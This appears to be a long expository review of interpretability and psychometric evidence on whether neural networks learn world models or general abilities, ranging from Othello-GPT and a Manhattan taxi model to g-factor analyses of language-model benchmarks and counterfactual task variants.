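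Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define success by behaviour instead. A model recovers the domain if it can produce every legal sequence of moves and no illegal ones. A model that gets every next move right after every possible history meets this definition. But a program can get almost every next move right with no information about the board. They imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a column rarely fills up before the end of the game.

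They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead. In the compression test, two different histories lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and when a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should allow it only after that one. These tests are harder to pass by luck, but a large enough lookup table would pass them, and a model with a good map could fail by losing track of its position.

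### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to find a world model inside a network used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

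In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, with each square represented by an arbitrary symbol, so it was given neither the rules nor the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. They trained another network without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. It made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on games that weren't in its training data, so memorized games can't explain this accuracy.

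Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. The same probes got about 26 percent wrong on the untrained network, which suggests they weren't simply working out the board from the list of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes also work if they are trained to identify whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This encoding suits the task because legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour.

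To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the change in several layers because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the network's new predictions wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per position, down from 2.68 before the edit. The edit worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned from examples what follows such positions, so this is strong evidence that it uses the board to predict legal moves.

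Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. The similarity makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show how any of the networks work out the state of the board.

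### A board built from local rules

In a 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 and co-authors argued that Othello-GPT combines many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. A programmer would instead write one procedure for trapping discs and apply it to every square in every direction.

In one of these rules, a neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". The four squares lie in a row starting at the edge of the board, so the rule is in effect a guess that the move trapped the discs beside it. An earlier neuron suppresses the rule if B4 is empty.

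The guess is sometimes wrong, because the move may have trapped discs along a column or diagonal and left the row unchanged. The network then takes more layers to reach the right board. The rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the same pattern two rows down needs different neurons.

The network's estimate of who owns a square often rises and falls several times from layer to layer before it settles, which is further evidence of many fallible rules adding and subtracting support. The network seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the end. For about three-quarters of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in one of three later layers that detects almost exactly the patterns that allow one particular move. Switching off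 such a neuron in a layer before the last changed the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percent on average, so no single neuron determines whether the network predicts a move. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because moves to corners and edges are more often legal late in the game.

The evidence is better for how the network chooses moves than for how it computes the board, where the post traces only one rule for ownership in full. The post concedes that the network might also contain a compact algorithm.

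A reader pointed out that the obvious algorithm, updating the previous board after each move as a person does, is hard to fit into a transformer. Othello-GPT completes its board only in a late layer. By the time later layers can use the finished board for the previous move, the network has already computed the current one. Another commenter suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do.

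The two accounts of Othello-GPT are compatible, because one describes what the network represents and the other how it computes that representation. A world model can be computed by many narrow rules. In Othello-GPT, the rules for updating the board all contribute to a single representation of it, which the neurons that determine moves use as input.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. They turned each taxi trip into a sequence with an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks.

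All three models did very well on ordinary trips. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of origins and destinations. The random-walk model produced legal routes 99 percent of the time and did best overall. It passed the distinction test almost perfectly but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on compression, because it often allowed different continuations for two routes that led to the same intersection.

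Vafa and colleagues asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew the streets those routes would require. Although their drawing program used real streets wherever it could, the map for the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just occasional random slips.

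The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route model's turns with its lowest-ranked legal turn, the share of its routes that were legal fell from 99 to 66 percent. The random-walk model was far more robust, but when they replaced three-quarters of its turns, only 51 percent of its routes were legal. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

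They found a similar gap in language models solving three-person seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted different continuations for two equivalent sets of clues. Both the puzzles and the rides show that a model can do a task well and still treat equivalent situations differently, but neither result shows what inside the model causes this.

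### Finding the streets inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published an analysis of the internal activity of the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in the activity, or feature, for each intersection. They then identified the taxi's position by finding the feature that best matched the current activity. This method was at least 90 percent accurate at 99.6 percent of intersections.

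The researchers tested whether TaxiGPT uses these features by changing its internal representation of the taxi's position. In each of 200 sampled scenes, the taxi was one turn from its goal, and they replaced the feature for its position with the feature for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the goal. TaxiGPT chose the turn that suited the new position 93 percent of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so only 8 percent of the time when they substituted a random intersection feature.

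A map needs streets as well as intersections, so they also tested the streets. They inserted the feature for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's feature grew most. For 76.6 percent of the streets tested, it was the correct next intersection, and for 93.3 percent the correct one was in the top five. There were 4,516 candidates, so chance can't explain this. In a separate test on ordinary rides, probes identified where each legal turn would lead with 89.2 percent accuracy, even at intersections left out of their training. The evidence for streets is weaker than for intersections, but it is hard to reconcile with the tangled map drawn from the outputs.

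TaxiGPT also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a circle in its activity that represents the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction for 12 turns, the taxi's path typically ended within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed the compass, more than 99 percent of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips in this test that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 percent.

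Heading towards the goal is a heuristic that works well on Manhattan's grid but could fail in a city with many dead ends. TaxiGPT seems to combine a fairly accurate map with this simple rule for choosing among the legal turns. The mechanisms Beckmann and colleagues describe do not include a search through the map for a complete route.

### How a good map gives bad directions

TaxiGPT's activity at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers, so it can have at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections and fits most of the variation between them into 244 dimensions. The features for different intersections therefore overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. When the model activates the feature for one intersection, it partly activates others.

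Suppose that the signal for the true position has strength $w$, and that the feature for a wrong intersection lies at an angle $\theta$ to the true one. The wrong feature then gets a reading of $w\cos\theta$ from the overlap alone. If noise in the activity adds $n$ more to the wrong reading than to the right one, the wrong intersection comes out ahead when

$$n > w(1-\cos\theta).$$

In the model's activity, an intersection's direction is on average 48.1 degrees from that of its closest neighbour. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so noise a third as strong as the true signal is enough to make the model confuse the two intersections. When the signal is weak, even less noise is enough.

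Most such slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. If the model confuses two of them, the turn it chooses is usually legal at both. It can then recover because it infers its position partly from its recent positions. On rides of about 30 turns, erasing all traces of past positions reduced position-decoding accuracy from 99.8 to 14.8 percent, while keeping only the last six positions left it at 91.7 percent.

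Serious errors mostly occur in situations that were rare in training. The reconstructed map was based on rides between random pairs of intersections, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. These pairs were typically 32 turns apart, compared with nine in training. After 60 turns with at least 20 still to go, the position signal became much weaker and the noise was higher. Such positions made up only 0.1 percent of those in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of those in the stress test, but they accounted for 57 percent of the stress test's illegal turns. Overall, 8.5 percent of stress-test rides contained an illegal turn.

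Detours push the taxi into the same situation, since the least favoured turn usually leads away from the goal. In a version of the test that stopped forcing detours once the taxi had only just enough turns left, 25.6 percent of rides included an illegal turn. The compression test also depended on distance. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activity showed the correct shared intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, during the long continuations.

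If noise causes the errors, removing it should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues sorted most of the illegal turns into four kinds of failure. Erasing the noise among the position features in each kind cut the probability of illegal turns by 63 to 90 percent. Strengthening the correct position after every turn raised the share of fully legal stress-test rides from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

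The researchers had to supply the correct position for these repairs, so the improvement shows that the model can use its map when given the right position, but not that it can reliably find that position itself. More than a quarter of detour rides still failed. The original conclusion that TaxiGPT has not recovered Manhattan is therefore still correct by the behavioural definition, but the claim that its internal map is incoherent does not hold.

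### When good driving hides a bad map

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on other models. Two had as many layers as TaxiGPT but far fewer parameters. This design followed *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which found that adding layers helped much more than widening them. That paper also kept its test trips within the range covered in training, so that failures of long-distance planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map. Its own method trains a model to predict its next internal state as well as the next turn.

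| Model | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection decoded | Stress-test rides fully legal | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks (TaxiGPT) | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller model, also predicts next state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

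The shortest-route model finds nearly perfect routes on ordinary trips, but its internal map is poor, so the original diagnosis looks right for this model. Random walks cover far more ways of reaching each intersection, which probably explains why training on them produces better maps. The smaller random-walk model represents streets slightly less well than TaxiGPT but navigates better because it loses track of its position less often.

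An illegal turn late in a long ride is therefore weak evidence that the model has no map. A street that researchers can decode from the model's activity may also not help the model if it no longer tracks the taxi's position. The same caution applies to language models that fail when someone changes the rules of a familiar task.

### From orbits to forces

A good world model should help with new tasks as well as new routes. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also let people calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's law.

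They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that already represents masses and distances in a usable form should need few examples, because the force is a simple function of them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The model predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple learning method the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks.

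The model probably doesn't contain the strange formulas as laws, since a search of this kind will find some formula even for erratic predictions. The model's failure to learn forces from a few examples is better evidence, because it shows that whatever the model learned about orbits didn't transfer easily to forces.

In a related Othello experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model further to report the whole board. It often reported the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. They suggest that such models group together boards that allow the same moves and may represent only enough of the board to find those moves. TaxiGPT groups intersections in the same way but can still tell almost all of them apart, so such grouping doesn't rule out a detailed world model.

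*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure to how it received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. In the released model, Liu and colleagues found only a blurred version of the order of the bins. A circular orbit appeared in its representations as a fuzzy cloud, which makes distances hard to calculate.

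They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the models would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because for a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the sun's pull. In a model limited to two positions, linear probes could read the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$), but the size and shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the probes could read the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The model with the longer history also predicted distant positions more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

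Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse method as curve-fitting that comes close to memorizing the training data. That seems too harsh, since every closed orbit around a single sun is an ellipse, including orbits absent from the training data. A network that has not learned Newton's law may still have learned a general law, though one with fewer uses.

Their evidence for Newton's law also has limits. They kept the sun's mass constant, so the models did not have to learn how mass affects the force. The probes show that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it to predict the next position. Researchers could test this with an edit like those made to Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT. They would double the represented force, change nothing else, and check whether the predicted position shifts towards the sun by the amount Newton's equation gives.

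## Why scores on different tests rise together

The networks that learned Othello, Manhattan and planetary orbits each worked in a single domain. Researchers can find out whether a system has abilities that extend across domains by comparing its results on many different tests, as psychologists have done with people for over a century. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. According to *High-performing teams*, he saw that one could therefore predict the rest of a pupil's grades from a few of them. A pupil with high marks in botany, for example, would probably do well in mathematics and music.

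People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying ability, *g*, which he compared to mental energy. If he was right, people have a general process that helps with every kind of problem, which would support the view that broad competence comes from unified reasoning. But the same correlations can arise without any general process.

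### From a table of correlations to one factor

Suppose that a person's score on test $i$, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i.$$

The value of $g$ is the same for all of a person's tests. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly test $i$ depends on $g$, and $e_i$ covers everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Factor analysis starts with the table of correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce it. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that this share, averaged over all the tests, is typically 40 to 60 percent in people.

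Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, this first component accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55 percent of the variance in scores. This percentage is largely the average correlation in another form, so a high figure is not additional evidence for a single cause.

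In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern of scores on different tests rising together, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g is a single capacity that would explain the pattern, and psychologists have argued for most of their field's history about whether it exists.

### A perfect g factor from separate abilities

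In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could produce a g factor even if there were no general ability. He imagined that the mind contains a large pool of small abilities and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose the pool has $n$ abilities, which vary independently from person to person and by the same amount, and a test score is the sum of the abilities it draws on. If one test uses a fraction $p$ of the pool and another uses a fraction $q$, they share about $pqn$ abilities. Their correlation is

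$$r = \frac{pqn}{\sqrt{pn}\,\sqrt{qn}} = \sqrt{pq}.$$

This is the product of $\sqrt{p}$ and $\sqrt{q}$, exactly the form that a single factor requires. Four tests that use 64, 25, 36 and 49 percent of the pool would correlate like this:

| | Test A (64%) | Test B (25%) | Test C (36%) | Test D (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | – | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Test B | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Test C | 0.48 | 0.30 | – | 0.42 |
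| Test D | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.42 | – |

One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 reproduces every number in the table, although the pool contains no general ability. Only about 3 percent of the small abilities would affect all four tests, and each would contribute very little. In this model, a test's loading is also its correlation with the sum of the whole pool. A person's g therefore measures the combined strength of their small abilities. A system made only of narrow rules could produce the same result, as long as different tests draw on overlapping sets of those rules.

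If every test used half the pool, every correlation would be 0.5, close to the average in people. Real correlations don't fit a single factor this well, because tests of similar skills, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly than chance overlap would predict. Psychologists therefore usually place broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between g and the individual tests. Thomson's model can account for this if similar tests use the same region of the pool. Its main weakness is that it gives no way to list the small abilities or count how many a test uses, so the fractions can be adjusted to fit almost any data.

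Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived the idea in 2016 as *process overlap theory*. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, their version includes specialized processes and executive processes that operate across domains. The executive processes control attention and keep the parts of a problem in mind. Very different tests need them, so someone who keeps losing track of the question may do badly on both a verbal and a spatial puzzle. Because many tasks share these processes, they would be a modest form of unified reasoning, but g would measure their effect combined with that of everything else the tests have in common.

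### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For instance, reasoning well helps a child work out what unfamiliar words mean, and knowing more words helps the child follow more complicated arguments.

A version with only two abilities shows how this works. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the levels the abilities would reach separately, and suppose these are unrelated and vary equally. If each ability also gains a fraction $c$ of the other's level, they settle at

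$$x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1.$$

Solving the two equations gives $x_1 = (K_1 + cK_2)/(1-c^2)$, and the same for $x_2$ with the subscripts exchanged. The correlation between the two abilities is then

$$r = \frac{2c}{1+c^2}.$$

With $c = 0.25$, the correlation is 0.47, again within the usual human range. Nothing in the child corresponds to g before the abilities develop, and afterwards g only summarizes how far they have developed together.

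### The case for a real general process

Supporters of psychological g can point to studies, cited by Krakauer, in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and g predicted education, job performance and health. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* lists mental speed among the proposed explanations. Another candidate is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with better working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests, even when the two kinds of test have little content in common.

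Thomson's pool would also produce the agreement between sets of tests, so this agreement doesn't favour a single process. If every test draws on half the pool, total scores on two separate sets of 20 tests would correlate at 0.95, because both sets sample so much of the pool. Success in jobs and education presumably draws on many abilities too, so a good measure of the total should predict it. The link with working memory is more informative, because it identifies a specific process that many tasks may share. However, working memory already has this role in process overlap theory, and a task designed to measure it may also depend on other factors, such as strategy and familiarity with numbers.

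Other species also show the pattern. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found a g factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites evidence from mice. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues extended the argument about what causes g to other species. The main alternative there is a collection of special abilities, each evolved for a particular problem, such as finding stored food. A positive manifold in animals doesn't rule out special abilities, for the same reasons as in people. It can also have causes unrelated to cognition. An anxious mouse may do badly on every task, and a hungry one may try harder whenever the reward is food.

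### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of problems, as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They concluded that three related abilities explained the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning and predicting ordinary text. Together these accounted for 82 percent of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse, which is hard to explain with a single ability. They acknowledge that their factor model fitted the data rather poorly. Several of the 29 language models were also different sizes of the same system.

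Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 entries on a public site. All 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73, well above the average correlation among human test-takers. They expected four groups of related abilities below the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

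The correlations may be higher for models than for people partly because the models' scores are more reliable. Models don't get tired, so a test can contain thousands of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those people take, and none measured spatial ability. Neither explanation seems enough, since even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

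In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined the benchmark scores of 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first principal component of the scores was close to an average of all eight benchmarks, and the second emphasized mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor was enough to describe the scores of 156 models. Krakauer collected data on 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had complete scores on five common benchmarks.

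*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research institute Epoch AI, analysed newer and more varied benchmarks, including tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task. The second component was high for models that did well on such tasks but worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude because the five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of it. The component was only borderline significant.

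| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation on the first factor | What the next factor captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | mathematics and programming |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | hard reasoning against routine execution |
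| Epoch AI | – | from a pool of 39 | about half | long tasks against vision and mathematics |

The percentages come from different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank how general the models are. The 90 percent figure comes from five well-known benchmarks, and the lowest figure comes from the most varied set. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the general component look stronger than it is.

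Krakauer argues that the general factor masks specialized abilities. After he removed the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. This is less striking than it seems, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero. If the remaining variation is similar across the benchmarks, the average correlation must be close to −1/4, regardless of the models' abilities.

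Among the exceptions, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, at 0.59, and school word problems with short programming tasks, at 0.53. This suggests that models differ in whether they are relatively better at hard reasoning or at routine execution. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

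### Why models improve at everything together

If psychologists gave the same tests to a group of children aged 4 to 18, the scores would correlate very highly because nearly all of them would rise with age. Even foot size would correlate with vocabulary and arithmetic. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Samples of language models often mix old and new systems, and small and very large ones, so much of the general factor may reflect how developed each model is.

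In people of the same age, g is a difference between individuals whose brains developed in broadly similar ways. In models, developers decide how large a network is and how much computing power and data go into its training. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the general component $S$ rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, $C$:

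$$S \approx \theta \log C + \nu.$$

Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability, as described by the constants $\theta$ and $\nu$. Computing power could produce a strong general factor even if no two benchmarks shared an internal mechanism. Suppose computing power accounts for a share $s_1$ of the variation on one benchmark and $s_2$ on another, and the remaining variation is unrelated. The correlation is then $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$, the same formula as in Thomson's model. If large models simply learn more separate skills, starting with the most frequently useful ones, their scores will also rise together.

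To account for progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only the differences from that line. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so release date is not the whole explanation. However, this adjustment does not remove the effect of model size, because companies release small and large models at the same time. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Most of the improvement came by about 10 billion parameters, and gains beyond that size were more gradual.

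Models also learn from much of the same text, so a better collection of web pages can raise their scores in history, law and programming together. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and train their models to do well on all of them. Nobody designs the human population to score well on a set of intelligence tests. A company that paid separately for progress in mathematics, programming and medicine would produce a model with higher scores in all three, even if the work on one didn't improve the others.

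### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses this common movement to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI describes a version that combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the form that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

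$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If $\alpha_b$ were 0.1, a model 10 points higher should score about 73 percent and a model 20 points lower about 12 percent. A single fit estimates all these values, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks.

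Epoch AI sets the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index assumes a single dimension rather than testing for one. Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's score by training for particular benchmarks.

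The assumption is a good approximation for many comparisons. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on two benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A wide spread of release dates raises these correlations too, because models released several years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

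### Predicting scores on other tests

Researchers can use a general factor to predict how a system will do on a test it hasn't taken, as Spearman did with school subjects. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how the main components of simple benchmark scores related to performance on longer tasks, which require a series of actions. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on the longer tasks from its simple benchmark results. Programming ability mattered most, so the prediction depended on more than the general component.

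Predictions for a single test can still be far from the actual score. In the data from Ilić and Gignac, the general factor left 34 percent of the variation unexplained, and scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even if we knew a model's general factor exactly, a prediction from it alone would typically be off by about $20 \times \sqrt{0.34} \approx 12$ points.

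The relationship also holds only for systems and tests similar to those in the sample. Most people find the visual puzzles in some benchmarks easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and those models correctly on both. *ADELE technical blog* makes the related criticism that the number of factors changes with the models and benchmarks researchers choose. An ability that all the models have to the same degree produces no differences in their scores, so factor analysis can't detect it, even if it is a perfectly general reasoning process.

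### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in models. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

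Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on industry-specific training material, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. But training on that material might still help with other tasks.

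Neither world corresponds exactly to one kind of internal mechanism. A model could use shared parts for arithmetic wherever it occurs and still need separate training for law, and a bag of heuristics could transfer well between tasks that use the same rules. To learn about mechanisms, researchers have to change one thing and see what else changes. They could train copies of one model on a single skill, keeping its size fixed, and measure whether unrelated scores improve more than in copies given the same amount of other training. Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for one task and tested the models on other tasks.

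As a simpler check, Epoch AI suggests testing models on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that they haven't seen in training, to see whether their scores still follow the general factor. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

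## Altered and lengthened tasks as tests for general procedures

Even without knowing what a model has practised, researchers can take a task it does well and change one rule so that the practised answer becomes wrong but the same kind of procedure still works. The altered task is called a *counterfactual variant*. Researchers can also test for *length generalization*, which is success on problems longer than any in the model's training. A general algorithm for addition should work on both kinds of problem, because column addition works in any number base and for any number of digits. Stored answers and most narrow rules should fail.

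In base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8, 27 + 62 = 100. Each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so a column that adds up to nine gives 0 and carries 1. In the right column, 7 and 2 make nine. In the left column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Converting to base ten confirms the result, since 27 stands for 25, 62 stands for 56, and their sum is 81, or nine nines. Someone who adds by habit in base ten gets 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9. The loop in the 200-entry adder works here unchanged, and only its table differs, with 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 entries.

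### A new rule for an old task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks in this way and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on them. The models had to add in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and run programs in an invented version of Python. For addition, the paper used only sums whose answers differ from those in base ten.

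A model might fail such a test because it didn't take in the new rule. To check this, the researchers also asked easier questions that depend on the rule, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (it is 20). These are GPT-4's scores on some of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
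| Add two-digit numbers | base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Run a short program | list positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give coordinates of objects in a room | compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Name a note in a melody | a different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
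| Finger a guitar chord | lowest string tuned down | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often failed to apply it. With rotated compass directions, it scored below the 17 percent expected from guessing, so its mistakes there were probably systematic. Its performance may have dropped less in logic because a model can undo the change. If a premise about dogs now mentions headphones, the model can put the dogs back and solve the familiar problem.

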